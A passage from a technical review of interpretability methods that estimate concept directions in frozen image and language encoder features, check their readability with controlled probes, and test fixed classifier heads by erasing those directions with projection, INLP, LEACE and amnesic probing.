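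How much pairing matters depends on the estimator. Zaigrajew and colleagues tested this with transparent watermarks, which they could add to any photograph. They trained ten-class classifiers on pictures watermarked with their class names, then added the word "husky" to pictures of cats, which lowered the CLIP-based classifier's accuracy on cats by 42 points. They estimated the watermark's direction in three ways. The first used pairs of cat pictures, the second used pairs from all ten classes, and the third compared one set of watermarked pictures with a different set without the watermark. The table gives the share of the lost accuracy not recovered after removing each direction from the features, so 0 is full recovery and 1 is none.

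| Method | Cats, paired | All classes, paired | All classes, unpaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Logistic regression | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Linear SVM | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| LAT | 0.06 | 0.00 | 1.3 |

Breaking up the pairs hardly affected the difference of means, because the other differences between the pictures average out over hundreds of them. But LAT (Linear Artificial Tomography) went from the best method to the worst. LAT takes the differences between pictures with and without the concept, scales each to length 1, and finds the line along which they vary most. Each difference contains little except the watermark when the pictures are true pairs. If the pictures are unrelated, most of the difference comes from the rest of what the two photographs show, which does not average out when LAT computes the line of largest variation.

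The difference of means can still need pairing or class-conditional estimation. The watermark appeared on all ten classes in the estimation data, so there was no class confound to remove. In Waterbirds, sampling unpaired pictures without regard to class would introduce one.

Results from Zaigrajew and colleagues also give some support for estimating within the class of interest even when no confound exists. They tested two watermarks with two encoders. In all four combinations, logistic regression and the SVM recovered more accuracy when they used only the affected class than when they used pairs from all ten classes. The difference of means gained little or nothing for the word "husky" on cats, but for "church" on goldfish, its missing share with CLIP fell from 0.17 to 0.08. The test set had only 50 pictures of each class, so differences of this size amount to one or two pictures.

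The table gives another reason not to choose a direction by how well it detects the concept. When trained on pairs from all classes, the SVM detected the watermark with a score of 0.99 and LAT with 0.83, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Yet removing LAT's direction restored all of the lost accuracy, while removing the SVM's restored about a sixth of it.

### Small groups and separate data

An investigator who has no pairs depends on the rarest combination of class and concept, which in the Waterbirds training set is the 56 waterbirds on land. If n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of pictures with and without the concept, sampling noise adds an error to v_c whose average squared length is

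V × (1/n₁ + 1/n₀)

Here V is the sum of the variances of all the features within a group. Most of the estimation error comes from the smaller group, so having 1,057 waterbirds on water doesn't make up for having only 56 on land.

Suppose the true gap is 1 and each of ResNet-50's 2,048 features has a variance of about 0.05, so V is about 100. The gap is then about 4.5 times the noise along the true direction, which makes the background very easy to read if that direction is known. But for waterbirds, the squared error is 1.88, compared with a squared gap of 1, so the estimated direction would typically have a cosine of only about 0.59 with the true one. For landbirds, with 184 pictures on water, the cosine would be about 0.80.

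The gap along a direction should be measured on different pictures from those used to estimate the direction. With these figures, the gap would appear to be about 1.7 on the 1,113 waterbirds used for the estimate, because the noise in the averages counts as part of the gap. On new pictures, the gap along the same direction would be about 0.59. Even if the background had no effect on the features, the original pictures would show a gap of about 1.4, while new ones would show 0 on average.

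The validation set is better for estimating the directions than the training set. It has 133 waterbirds on each background and 466 or 467 landbirds on each. This balance makes the squared error about a fifth lower for waterbirds and a quarter lower for landbirds, even though the validation set has only a quarter as many pictures. The encoder was also not fitted to these pictures, so their features are more like those of new pictures. Using the validation set leaves the test set free for measuring the head's response.

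Lu and Ji estimate a direction for each class from features centred on that class's average, then check it by projecting images from a separate audit split onto it. If the direction seems unreliable, they set its weight to zero and restore nothing in that class. This is a sensible precaution, but it leaves no result for that class, which should not count as evidence that the head ignores the concept there.

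Balanced validation sets are rarely available in real applications. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared five methods for repairing classifiers that rely on shortcuts. Two of the five use a concept direction. They kept the data scarce and the shortcut strong in both the training and validation sets, and found that the lack of counterexamples made choosing models and settings unreliable. They also tried replacing known group labels with clusters of heatmaps showing the image regions behind each decision, but this worked poorly when the features were complex or the groups very unequal in size. Without reliable labels, an investigator cannot form the groups needed to calculate v_c.

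The number of pictures needed depends on the concept and the method. In the tests by Zaigrajew and colleagues, differences of means stabilised at about 300 pictures per group for CelebA attributes and at 50 to 100 for watermarks. Probes on CelebA were still improving at 500.

The average effect on a linear head's margin is much easier to estimate than the direction. The dot product of v_c and the margin weights equals the average margin of pictures with the concept minus that of pictures without it, so only noise in the margin affects the estimate, not noise in all 2,048 features. With 56 waterbirds in one group and 1,057 in the other, the standard error is about 0.14 of the margin's standard deviation. The same 56 pictures can therefore give a fairly precise average effect but a poor direction, and a poor direction matters if the investigator wants to edit individual pictures along it.

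### Scaling the features

Features often have very different scales, and scaling affects filters and patterns differently. If the first feature in the earlier two-feature example is multiplied by 1,000, the pattern becomes (1,000, 0) and still points along the first feature. The filter becomes (0.00278, −2.22), which points almost entirely along the second feature, which the concept doesn't affect, even though the probe's predictions don't change.

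Pahde and colleagues found that dividing each feature by its maximum brought filters closer to the true direction, but patterns were still closer with every preprocessing method they tried. An investigator who rescales the features to estimate a direction has to convert the direction back to the original scale before passing the edited features to the fixed head.

### Comparing the directions of different classes

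The usual measure of agreement between the classes' concept directions is their cosine. On Waterbirds, Zaigrajew and colleagues estimated a "land" direction from landbirds and a "water" direction from waterbirds, so the two should be opposite if the background affects both types of bird alike. With the signs aligned, the cosines between the difference-of-means directions were 0.76 for CLIP, 0.50 for DINOv2 and 0.82 for SigLIP.

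Noise can lower the cosine between two estimated directions even when the true directions are the same. With the noise assumed above for the training set, the estimated directions had cosines with the true ones of 0.59 for waterbirds and 0.80 for landbirds. Two such estimates would have a cosine of about 0.59 × 0.80 = 0.47 with each other, even if the background shifted both types of bird in the same way. Since there were so few mismatched birds, noise could explain most of the gap between DINOv2's cosine of 0.50 and 1.

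The investigator can estimate this ceiling from the data by randomly splitting each class into two halves with the same mix of backgrounds, estimating v_c in each half, and computing the cosine r between the two estimates. Averaging r over many splits makes it more stable. The reliability of the whole-class estimate is then approximately R = 2r/(1 + r), and if two classes share the same true direction, the expected cosine between their estimates is about √(R₁ × R₂). In the example, r would be about 0.21 for waterbirds and 0.47 for landbirds, so R would be 0.35 and 0.64, and the ceiling would be 0.47. An observed cosine of 0.45 would then be consistent with a shared direction, but 0.1 would suggest a real difference if it stayed well below the ceiling when the investigator resampled the pictures.

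The cosine weights all feature dimensions equally, including those the head ignores. For a head with margin weights (2, 1, 0), the class directions (0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 3) have a cosine of only 0.32, yet both move the margin by 1, because they differ only in the third coordinate, which the head ignores. The directions (0, 1, 0) and (−0.4, 1, 0) have a cosine of 0.93, but the first moves the margin by 1 and the second by 0.2. The margin effects in each class are therefore worth comparing as well as the cosines.

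If the concept directions agree across classes, averaging them reduces the noise. Fitting one regression of the features on both class and concept does this automatically, giving each class a weight proportional to n₁n₀/(n₁ + n₀), where n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of examples in that class with and without the concept. In the Waterbirds training set, landbirds get 77 percent of the weight and waterbirds 23 percent. This weighting is efficient if the classes share one direction. Otherwise, the estimate mainly describes landbirds, and the investigator might apply it to a waterbird in a forest without realizing this.

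A real disagreement between the class directions can have several causes. The concept label may cover different things in different classes, for example if gulls mostly appear over the sea and ducks mostly on ponds. Another property may accompany the concept in only one class. The encoder may also represent the same scenery differently depending on the bird in front of it. In the extreme case, the concept shifts the features by (0, 1, 0) in one class and by (0, −1, 0) in the other. The average shift is then zero, so a test based on it would find no concept direction, even though the head may respond to the concept in both classes. Keeping the directions separate avoids this problem. Dividing the label more finely, for example into sea and pond, can show whether the disagreement came from the label or the encoder.

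## Checking that the concept is readable, and what that shows

Before editing any features, the investigator needs to know whether a probe can read the concept from them. A careless check will nearly always suggest that it can. In the Waterbirds training set, for example, a probe that detects only the type of bird can predict the background with 95 percent accuracy, because bird type and background usually match.

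Training a separate probe for each type of bird removes this clue. But a probe that always predicts "land" is still right for 95 percent of the landbirds, so the investigator also has to balance the backgrounds within each class, either by sampling equal numbers of images with each background or by averaging the accuracies on the two backgrounds. An uninformative probe then scores 50 percent. The Waterbirds validation set is already balanced in this way.

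Accuracy on the pictures that trained the probe doesn't show that the concept is readable. The validation set has 266 waterbirds and ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, so a linear classifier can almost always fit even a random labelling of those birds perfectly. The usual solution is cross-validation. The investigator splits the pictures into five parts, trains the probe on four, tests it on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has served as the test. Related pictures belong in the same part. CelebA, for instance, has about 20 photographs of each celebrity, and if these are split across parts, the probe can recognise a face in the test that it learned in training.

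Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights is a sensible choice of probe. It is linear, like most heads, and the investigator can set the penalty strength by a further round of cross-validation within the training parts.

### Shuffled labels and control tasks

To see what accuracy chance alone would produce, the investigator shuffles the background labels among the pictures of each class and repeats the whole procedure, perhaps 200 times. With 266 waterbirds, most of the shuffled probes should score roughly between 44 and 56 percent. A score of 55 percent with the real labels would therefore be weak evidence that the background is readable, but the 85.0 percent that Lu and Ji measured for their ordinary network is far above this range.

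The shuffling has to stay within each class. In unbalanced data, shuffling across classes also breaks the link between bird and background, so a probe that uses only the bird would easily beat its shuffled versions. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) takes a similar precaution with language models, where a state's position in a chain of reasoning already helps to predict its label. It shuffles labels only among states at the same position, and all 50 of its main probes still did better with the real labels.

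Shuffling can't reveal whether a probe reads the concept or recognises individuals. A celebrity's gender label is the same in every photograph, so a CelebA probe could learn gender by recognising each person. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, addressed the same problem in language, where a probe for parts of speech might memorise words. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, the same at every occurrence, so a probe could learn this control task only by memorising. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

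On features from the language model ELMo, a linear probe scored 97.2 percent on the real task and 71.2 percent on the control task, which uses arbitrary labels. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8 percent. The hidden layer added 0.1 points of accuracy on the real task and 21.6 points on the control, which is a good argument for linear probes. Selectivity, the gap between real and control accuracy, can also change which layer looks better. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher real accuracy than its second (97.2 against 96.6 percent), but the second was more selective (31.4 against 26.0 points).

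For CelebA, the equivalent control gives each celebrity a random label and tests the probe on other photographs of the same people. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) supports controlled baselines but objects to assigning labels this way. A word like "love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task always gives it the same label, so the best solution is to memorise the labels and the task no longer resembles the real one. Where individuals can be identified, testing on people who are absent from the probe's training data is a simpler and more direct way to deal with memorisation.

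### Comparison with an untrained encoder

Some concepts are readable from almost any rich set of features, including those of a network with random weights. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026, *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*) measured how much this matters for DINOv3, a family of image transformers trained without labels. They generated 10,000 drawings in each of two visual styles. Every drawing contains four people and two animals, and a linear probe predicts two position coordinates for each from DINOv3's 768 features. The score is R², the share of the variation in the true positions that the predictions account for, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

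| Encoder | Penalty | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3-B/16 | Fixed | 0.88 | 0.33 |
| DINOv3-B/16 | Cross-validated | 0.91 | 0.66 |
| ResNet-50 | Cross-validated | 0.93 | 0.95 |

The probes are ridge regressions, which penalise the squared size of the weights. Choosing the penalty by cross-validation instead of fixing it at 1 cut DINOv3's advantage over its untrained version from 0.55 to 0.25. The untrained features have 14 to 29 times less total variance, so a probe needs larger weights to use them, which the fixed penalty suppresses.

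A single feature is enough to show the effect. Suppose it determines the target exactly, and let S be the sum of its squared deviations from its average over the training pictures. Ridge regression with penalty α multiplies the ideal prediction by

S / (S + α)

With S = 10 and α = 1, this factor is 0.91 and R² is 0.99. If the feature's variance is 20 times smaller, S falls to 0.5, the factor to 0.33 and R² to 0.56, although the feature carries the same information. The investigator should therefore choose the penalty separately for each encoder.

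With ResNet-50, the untrained network did slightly better than the trained one. Kutluozen and colleagues left this network out of their counts because its untrained version had uncalibrated normalisation settings. But a linear probe on the raw pixels, shrunk to 32 by 32, did better still, with an R² of 0.995, because an object's position in such simple drawings is close to a linear function of the pixels. The contrast between trained and untrained features is clearer for photographs. Across CelebA's 40 attributes, trained DINOv3 features averaged 0.39 and untrained ones 0.07, though the fixed penalty probably exaggerates the difference.

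An untrained encoder shows how much of the concept's readability comes from training, but not whether the fixed head could use the concept. A head can put weight on a background feature whether the encoder learned it in training or it was already readable from the pixels, so the head may still use a concept that scores well with an untrained encoder.

A concept can also score high without accounting for most of the variance in the features. When Kutluozen and colleagues reversed the regression and predicted the features from the positions, the positions explained only 18 percent of the variance in trained DINOv3 features, compared with 2 percent in untrained ones.

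### Testing the probe on new classes

A probe can read a concept in every class even if the classes don't share a single concept direction. Suppose the concept shifts class A's features by (1, 0) and class B's by (0, 1), and pictures without the concept lie at (0, 0) in both classes. A probe with weights (1, 1) and a threshold of 0.5 is always right. But the two directions are perpendicular, and a probe trained only on class A, with weights (1, 0), is no better than chance on class B. Moving class B's features along class A's direction would change something unrelated to the concept in class B.

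To check whether the concept has the same direction in different classes, the investigator trains the probe on some classes and tests it on others. For Waterbirds, the investigator could train on landbirds and test on waterbirds, then do the reverse, or divide the birds by species. A difference between classes can move all the features past the probe's threshold, which would produce a score of 50 percent even if the direction were the same. Subtracting each class's average first helps prevent this, if the average is computed from equal numbers of pictures with and without the concept.

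Chen, Frank and Kementchedjhieva (2026), in *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders*, give a good example of splitting by class. They collected pictures of 708 kinds of objects with a typical colour, such as bananas, removed the colour and evened out the brightness. They then trained linear probes to predict the typical colour from frozen features and tested them on kinds of objects that were not in the training set, so a probe could not succeed just by learning the answer for each kind of object. At the best layer of each of five encoders, accuracy was between 40 and 44 percent, compared with 14 percent for always choosing the most common colour. A test object may still resemble a training object of the same colour, so the result doesn't establish that the encoders have a general direction for "yellow".

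Kutluozen and colleagues trained position probes on one drawing style and tested them on the other, after subtracting each style's average features. For trained DINOv3, the correlation between predicted and true positions fell from 0.91 within a style to 0.65 across styles. For the untrained version, it fell from 0.51 to 0.23. Much of the trained encoder's position information therefore lies along directions the two styles share, but a considerable part does not.

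Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026) provide the broadest evidence in *Do vision models know that three is three?*, which covers 46 encoders and ten concepts. For number, they used pictures of handwritten digits, raised fingers, rendered solid shapes and dots. Within each kind of picture, they matched every "two" with a similar "three" and subtracted one's features from the other's. They then measured the cosine between each pair's difference and an average difference, taken either from the other pairs of the same kind or from pairs of another kind. Randomly chosen pairs served as the baseline.

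Over all concepts, the cosine exceeded the baseline in 99.1 percent of tests within a kind and 52.2 percent of tests across kinds. For the change from two to three, the figures were 100 and 46.9 percent. The test within a kind is easy to pass and adds little to what a successful probe would show, because any reliable difference between the average "two" and the average "three" tends to produce a positive cosine. The test across kinds is more informative, and its results depended heavily on the concept. The pass rate was 99.3 percent for the change from dog to horse but only 18.3 percent for the change from dry to wet.

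The results also depended on the encoder. In a transformer trained on labelled images, 8 of the 12 comparisons between kinds of number pictures were indistinguishable from the baseline. In CLIP, which learns from images and their captions, all 12 were distinguishable from it. That doesn't make the directions the same, though. CLIP's cosines were 0.51 to 0.74 within a kind and only 0.08 to 0.29 across kinds. Noise in the individual pairs lowers both sets of figures, so it probably doesn't explain most of the drop.

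Sonthalia and colleagues distinguish two conditions stronger than separability. In the first, the concept moves every picture's features in the same direction, though perhaps by different distances. In the second, it moves them all by the same vector. A good probe score isn't evidence for either condition, but adding one fixed vector to all pictures assumes something close to the second.

### Readable classes that the fixed head gets wrong

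Sometimes the class itself can be read from the frozen features, but the fixed head fails to predict it. Three recent studies measured this by comparing the fixed head with a new or refitted head on the same features.

*Mechanistic Evidence for Preserved-but-Misaligned Representations in Non-IID FedAvg* (2026) studies federated training, in which several clients train copies of one network on their own data and a server averages the weights. The experiments used ten clients, 100 rounds of averaging and the ten-class CIFAR-10 dataset. In the uneven condition, most of each client's pictures came from a few classes. The main networks were sparse, with most weights set to zero during each client's training to make their workings easier to trace. A control experiment used ordinary dense networks. The table gives accuracy in percent.

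| Network and data | Fixed head | New probe, all training images | Head refitted on 200 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, even | 68.3 | 68.5 | 65.9 |
| Sparse, uneven | 43.1 | 64.7 | 53.3 |
| Dense, even | 74.2 | 74.2 | 62.7 |
| Dense, uneven | 49.9 | 65.8 | 60.7 |

The fixed head of the sparse, unevenly trained network classified no cat or deer images correctly. The paper interprets the refitted head's remaining shortfall, 53.3 against 68.3 percent, as a sign that the encoder had deteriorated too. But refitting on only 200 images also reduced the accuracy of the evenly trained networks, by 11.5 points in the dense case. The probes trained on all the images give a fairer comparison. Uneven training data lowered probe accuracy by 3.8 points in the sparse network and 8.4 in the dense one, but lowered the fixed heads' accuracy by about 25 and 24 points. Most of the lost accuracy therefore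 came from how the fixed heads used the features.

The study supports this with a further experiment, which trained a dictionary to translate features between the two sparse networks. The unevenly trained head scored 36.5 percent on translated features from the healthy network, less than the 40.5 percent it scored on its own features after the same processing. The healthy head scored 59.0 percent on translated features from the unevenly trained network.

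In continual learning, a network learns tasks one after another and often loses its ability to do the earlier ones. Trivedi and Melwani (2026), in *Catastrophic Forgetting as Accessibility Collapse*, split CIFAR-100 into ten tasks of ten classes and trained a ResNet-18 on them in sequence, without any method to prevent forgetting. Accuracy on the first task was 0.548 after learning it and 0.000 after all ten. They then froze the encoder and trained a new head on the first task's data, which reached 0.415, or 76 percent of the original accuracy. (Elsewhere the paper gives the original accuracy as 0.630, which would make it 66 percent.)

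The gap between the old head's 0.000 and the new head's 0.415 probably overstates how badly the old head's weights had deteriorated. Guessing among the ten original classes would give 0.1, so 0.000 suggests that the old head was choosing among all the classes learned so far and always chose a later one. We'd expect that after nine tasks in which the first ten classes were never the right answer. The new head had only ten classes to choose from. Comparing the old head's scores for those ten classes alone would show, without any training, how much of the gap comes from the old head having more classes to choose from.

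The new head's accuracy also doesn't prove that the network retained what it learned from the first task. Gao and colleagues' networks had features that could be used to recognize a class absent from their training data, so features learned from the other nine tasks may account for much of the 0.415. The right baseline is a network trained only on those nine tasks. Probes at different depths show that the drop in readability occurred in the last block of layers. Readability fell from 0.616 to 0.468 after that block but hardly changed or even improved after the three earlier ones.

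*Forgotten but Recognizable* (Cai, Kim and Joo, 2026) tested whether a class is readable from the features of a network that never saw it. This matters when a service releases feature vectors, because anyone who receives them can train a new classifier. If the service has promised to delete a person or category, the behaviour of its own head does not guarantee that the features no longer reveal it. In networks retrained on CIFAR-100 without certain classes, a new linear probe still recognised those classes 75.5 percent of the time, compared with 4.6 percent for a randomly initialised network. Over 21 combinations of datasets, networks and numbers of deleted classes, the probe averaged 80.1 percent on the original networks and 78.4 percent on the retrained ones, so excluding the data barely affected readability.

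Changing only the head leaves the probe's accuracy unchanged, because the features are identical. Cai and colleagues note this for unlearning methods that refit the head of a face recogniser with a frozen encoder, where it stayed at about 99 percent with one person deleted. Gao and colleagues also report a case in which an unlearning method called SCRUB reduced the fixed head's accuracy on the removed class to 0 percent, while a new linear head reached 74.8 percent.

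Cai and colleagues had to change the features to make the deleted classes unreadable. Their method first removes all the directions that don't affect the head's output, because new probes could otherwise still recover the deleted classes. It then moves the features of each deleted class to resemble those of the remaining classes. In the version that uses stored statistics for every class, a linear probe recovered 0.04 percent of the deleted classes' pictures on average, and a small nonlinear network recovered 0.09 percent. LEACE, an erasure method that makes the class averages equal, left 22.8 percent recoverable by the linear probe and 71.0 percent by the nonlinear one. A linear probe can therefore score low even when a more flexible classifier can easily recover the information.

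### Why a good new head does not repair the old one

A successful new head doesn't show that a simple edit of the features would make the old head work. In the federated study's small network, a new head has 4,096 weights for each of ten classes, and the probe's training can change all of them. Simple edits have much less freedom. Adding the same vector d to every picture's features adds Wd to the scores, which has the same effect as changing the head's ten constants. Removing a direction v of length 1 has the same effect as replacing W with

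W(I − vvᵀ)

This changes every row of W by a multiple of the same vector, whereas a new head can change each row in a different direction.

In the federated study, the healthy network's frozen head scored 12.7 percent on the unevenly trained network's features directly and 66.3 percent after a linear map converted them to the healthy network's coordinates. A linear map followed by a linear head is itself a linear head, so this result is a second demonstration that the classes are readable. It also replaces the failing head with a different one. Trivedi and Melwani tried a simpler repair on their network, shifting all its weights in the direction they had moved while learning the first task. Accuracy stayed near chance at every step size they tried.

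With only two classes, removing one direction can be enough to make the old head behave like a refitted one, apart from the constant. In the toy bird classifier, the margin weights are (2, 3) for bird and background. Suppose a refitted head has weights (2, 1). Removing the direction (−1, 2) from the features changes the old head's effective weights to (2.8, 1.4), which is 1.4 times the new ones. Such a direction exists whenever the two sets of margin weights have a positive dot product and aren't parallel, so its existence is not evidence about the concept. The background itself lies along (0, 1), and removing that direction would instead give the old head effective weights of (2, 0).

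## Removing the direction and watching the head

Once a probe has shown that a concept is readable from the features, the investigator can remove its direction and run the fixed head on the modified features. Different removal methods can lead to opposite conclusions about whether the head uses that direction.

### Four ways to remove a concept

The simplest edit is a projection. If v is the concept direction scaled to length 1, the edited features are

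z′ = z − (v · z) v

Projecting out v sets the coordinate along v to zero and leaves everything perpendicular to v unchanged. But zero may be far from any normal value. ResNet-50's features are averages of numbers that are never negative, so the coordinate might be 5 in pictures without the concept and 6 in pictures with it. If the head's sensitivity to v is 1, projection lowers the margins by 5 and 6 respectively. Only the difference of 1 comes from the concept, but the fixed head can't adjust its bias to offset the other 5, so many answers may flip for reasons unrelated to the concept.

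Mean replacement avoids this by setting the coordinate to a typical value m for the picture's class:

z′ = z − (v · z − m) v

The class average is a bad choice for m if the concept is a shortcut. The margin in the toy bird classifier is 2 × bird + 3 × background, and in the Waterbirds training set the background coordinate would average 0.9 for waterbirds and −0.9 for landbirds. Using these averages as m gives a waterbird in a forest a margin of 2 + 2.7 = 4.7, and the head classifies all four groups correctly. However, the head still uses the shortcut, because the edit has only given every bird its usual background. A better m is the midpoint between the class's average with the concept and its average without it. Here the midpoint is 0, so the waterbird's margin is 2. The edit requires each picture's true class, so it is suitable for a test but not for a repair.

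Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), introduced in *Null It Out* (2020), trains a linear probe for the concept, projects out the probe's weight vector, trains another probe on the result, and continues until the probes do no better than chance. For a yes-or-no concept, the features after k rounds are

z′ = Pₖ … P₂P₁z, where Pᵢ = I − uᵢuᵢᵀ

and uᵢ is the weight vector of the i-th probe, scaled to length 1. One round is seldom enough, partly because a probe's weights are a filter and not the direction in which the features move. In the earlier two-feature example, the concept moves the features by (1, 0), and the filter is (2.78, −2.22). Projecting out the filter still leaves a gap of (0.39, 0.49), from which a new probe classifies 59 percent of pictures correctly. A second round would remove the only dimension left.

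Projecting out (1, 0) removes the gap in one step. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) calls this mean projection, because the direction is a difference of means. On word vectors, one such projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, and it changed the words' nearest neighbours less.

Least-squares concept erasure, or LEACE, comes from Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*. It prevents linear classifiers from detecting the concept while changing the features as little as possible. For a yes-or-no concept, it measures the concept with the filter and subtracts it along the pattern:

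z′ = z − [f · (z − μ) / (f · v)] v, where f = Σ⁻¹v

Here μ is the average of the features and Σ is their covariance matrix. In the two-feature example, with features centred on zero, LEACE replaces the first feature with 0.8 times the second, the best linear guess at the first feature once the concept's contribution is gone. If half the pictures have the concept, the mean squared change is 0.61, compared with 1.25 for mean projection.

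For a linear head, mean projection is equivalent to changing the margin weights w to w − (w · v)v, and LEACE to changing them to w − [(w · v)/(f · v)]f. If the concept has no average effect on the margin, w · v is zero and neither edit changes the weights. Otherwise, both edits reduce the effect to zero. INLP guarantees neither result. One round can change the weights of a head that ignores the concept from (0, 1) to (0.49, 0.61), so the concept then moves the margin by 0.49.

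Mean replacement with the midpoint is a good default for a fixed linear head. LEACE disturbs the features less, but it needs a covariance matrix, which is hard to estimate for 2,048 features from the 266 waterbirds in the validation set. Plain projection is adequate if the investigator compares margins with and without the concept instead of counting answers. INLP is better suited to hiding a concept from new probes than to testing an existing head.

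LEACE guarantees that the average features are equal for pictures with and without the concept, but *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that linear scores can still rank pictures by the concept. Suppose a score is always 0 for pictures without the concept. For pictures with it, the score is 1 in nine out of ten and −9 in the tenth. Both averages are 0, yet a threshold of 0.5 classifies 95 percent of a balanced set correctly.

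If the concept labels are known, a simpler option is to take the difference in average features between pictures with and without the concept, and subtract it from the features of every picture that has the concept. EleutherAI's *oracle leace* warns that an edit based on the labels can make the concept easier for a nonlinear classifier to detect. For example, suppose a feature is always 0 or 1, and is 1 in 60 percent of pictures with the concept and 20 percent of those without. Subtracting 0.4 from the first group equalises the averages, but every picture with the concept then has a value of −0.4 or 0.6, while the rest still have 0 or 1, so a nonlinear classifier can separate the two groups perfectly.

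### Amnesic probing

In 2020, Elazar and colleagues introduced amnesic probing, which tests whether a model uses a property by removing it from the features. They ran INLP on BERT's final features for each word until a probe for some linguistic property scored within one point of always guessing the most common label. They then passed the edited features to BERT's unchanged word-prediction layer. If the model relies on the property to predict words, its accuracy should fall.

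The BERT experiment used two controls. One removed the same number of random directions to measure how much accuracy BERT would lose from any removal of that size. The other attached the property's true value to the edited features as a vector of 32 numbers and fine-tuned the layers that followed. If accuracy recovered, the property could account for the loss. This second control gives weaker evidence about a fixed head because fine-tuning partly replaces the head being tested.

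In the main experiment BERT could see the words it had to predict, so its accuracy started at about 94 percent. Removing dependency labels, which give each word's grammatical relation to another word, reduced accuracy to 7.1 percent. Removing fine-grained parts of speech reduced it to 12.3 percent, and removing coarse ones reduced it to 61.9 percent. Removing the labels for names of people, places and so on reduced it to 83.1 percent, compared with 92.6 percent after removing random directions instead.

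By contrast, removing the markers for the start and end of a phrase raised word-prediction accuracy by 0.2 and 0.3 points, even though probes identified them with 85.1 and 83.1 percent accuracy, compared with about 59 percent for guessing. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the effect of removal was about 0.09, but six properties are too few to establish that the two are unrelated.

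The result for dependency labels is much less convincing. INLP removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions to hide them, and removing 738 random dimensions left accuracy at only 12.3 percent. When BERT had to predict hidden words, INLP's count of removed directions reached 820, more than BERT's 768 dimensions. Accuracy fell to 4.7 percent with both INLP and the random control, so this version of the test was uninformative about dependency labels. Removing the phrase markers in this version also had a slight effect, lowering accuracy from 57.7 to 56.9 and 56.2 percent.

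### The 2025 repetition

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of the tests with INLP, mean projection and LEACE. Mean projection and LEACE needed to remove only one direction per label (41 for dependency labels, 45 for fine parts of speech and 12 for coarse ones), while INLP removed 779, 765 and 240. The table gives word-prediction accuracy in percent when the words were visible, with the matching random control in brackets.

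| Removal method | Dependency labels | Fine parts of speech | Coarse parts of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.1 | 94.1 | 94.1 |
| INLP, 2020 | 7.1 (12.3) | 12.3 (56.5) | 61.9 (89.7) |
| INLP, 2025 rerun | 8.7 (4.7) | 14.6 (4.9) | 73.0 (90.2) |
| Mean projection | 79.5 (94.0) | 65.4 (93.9) | 86.9 (94.1) |
| LEACE | 86.8 (93.7) | 71.0 (94.0) | 90.2 (94.0) |

In the rerun, removing random directions lowered performance more than INLP did for two of the three properties, so INLP gave no evidence that BERT used those two. With mean projection and LEACE, the random controls lowered performance by less than half a point, while removing the properties lowered it by between 4 and 29 points. This supports the original conclusion that BERT uses all three. The edits also removed the properties almost completely, since a probe for dependency labels scored 14.3 percent afterward, compared with 11.4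 percent for always guessing the most common label.

The repetition changed the size and order of the effects. In 2020, dependency labels had appeared to matter most, and removing them lowered accuracy by 87 points. With the newer methods, the loss was only 15 or 7 points, and fine parts of speech mattered more. The two newer methods left dependency labels equally hard to read, yet one lowered accuracy twice as much as the other. The size of a drop therefore depends partly on the erasure method, and it would be a mistake to report it as how much a head uses a concept.

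When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues restored the true labels and fine-tuned, accuracy rose to almost 97 percent with both newer methods, higher than before any removal. This suggests that the labels and fine-tuning added something BERT didn't have, as well as replacing what it had lost. With INLP, accuracy after restoring dependency labels was 87.1 percent.

They could not repeat the tests on phrase markers because the data was unavailable. The 2020 result probably still holds, though, because INLP's usual fault is removing too much, and even so, removing the markers did not hurt performance.

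### Collateral damage

Even a small edit can do a lot of damage if it removes the wrong direction. In the earlier confounded example, a head with margin weights (2, 0, 0) does not use the concept, and the margins of classes A and B are 8 apart. The pooled concept direction, (3.2, 1, 0), includes much of the class difference because the concept is more common in A. Projecting it out changes the effective weights to (0.18, −0.57, 0). The gap between the class margins falls from 8 to about 0.71, and the concept now moves the margin by −0.57.

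Suppose the features are centred on zero and each has random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. Removing the concept direction then lowers the head's accuracy from nearly 100 percent to about 63 percent, although the head never used the concept. A fall in accuracy alone therefore doesn't prove that a head uses a concept. Removing a random direction wouldn't expose the mistake, because in a large feature space it would hardly affect the head.

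Probing the edited features wouldn't reveal the problem either, unless the investigator probed each class separately, because a pooled probe for the concept would now score close to chance. The edit has hardly changed the concept's effect within each class, where it still moves the features by a vector of length 0.95, compared with 1 before, but it has removed most of the difference between the classes, which has shrunk from 4 to 1.2. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* therefore distinguishes between hiding a concept in the data as a whole and hiding it within each class of the task.

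Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, show that INLP is prone to this kind of damage. They prove that even when a concept's own features predict it perfectly, a probe trained to maximize the margin will still put weight on the class features if those help with the examples nearest the boundary. Projecting out the probe's weights then mixes the class and concept features, and repeated rounds can eventually destroy both.

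Kumar and colleagues tested this on text classifiers that should not have used the concept, because all their training examples had the same value of it. One classifier judged whether a sentence contradicts another, and the concept was the presence of negation words such as "never". They froze each classifier and ran INLP on data in which class and concept were correlated. The contradiction classifier's accuracy fell to chance at every level of correlation they tried, and accuracy on two Twitter classification tasks fell below 60 percent. Someone using amnesic probing would have concluded that all the classifiers used the concept.

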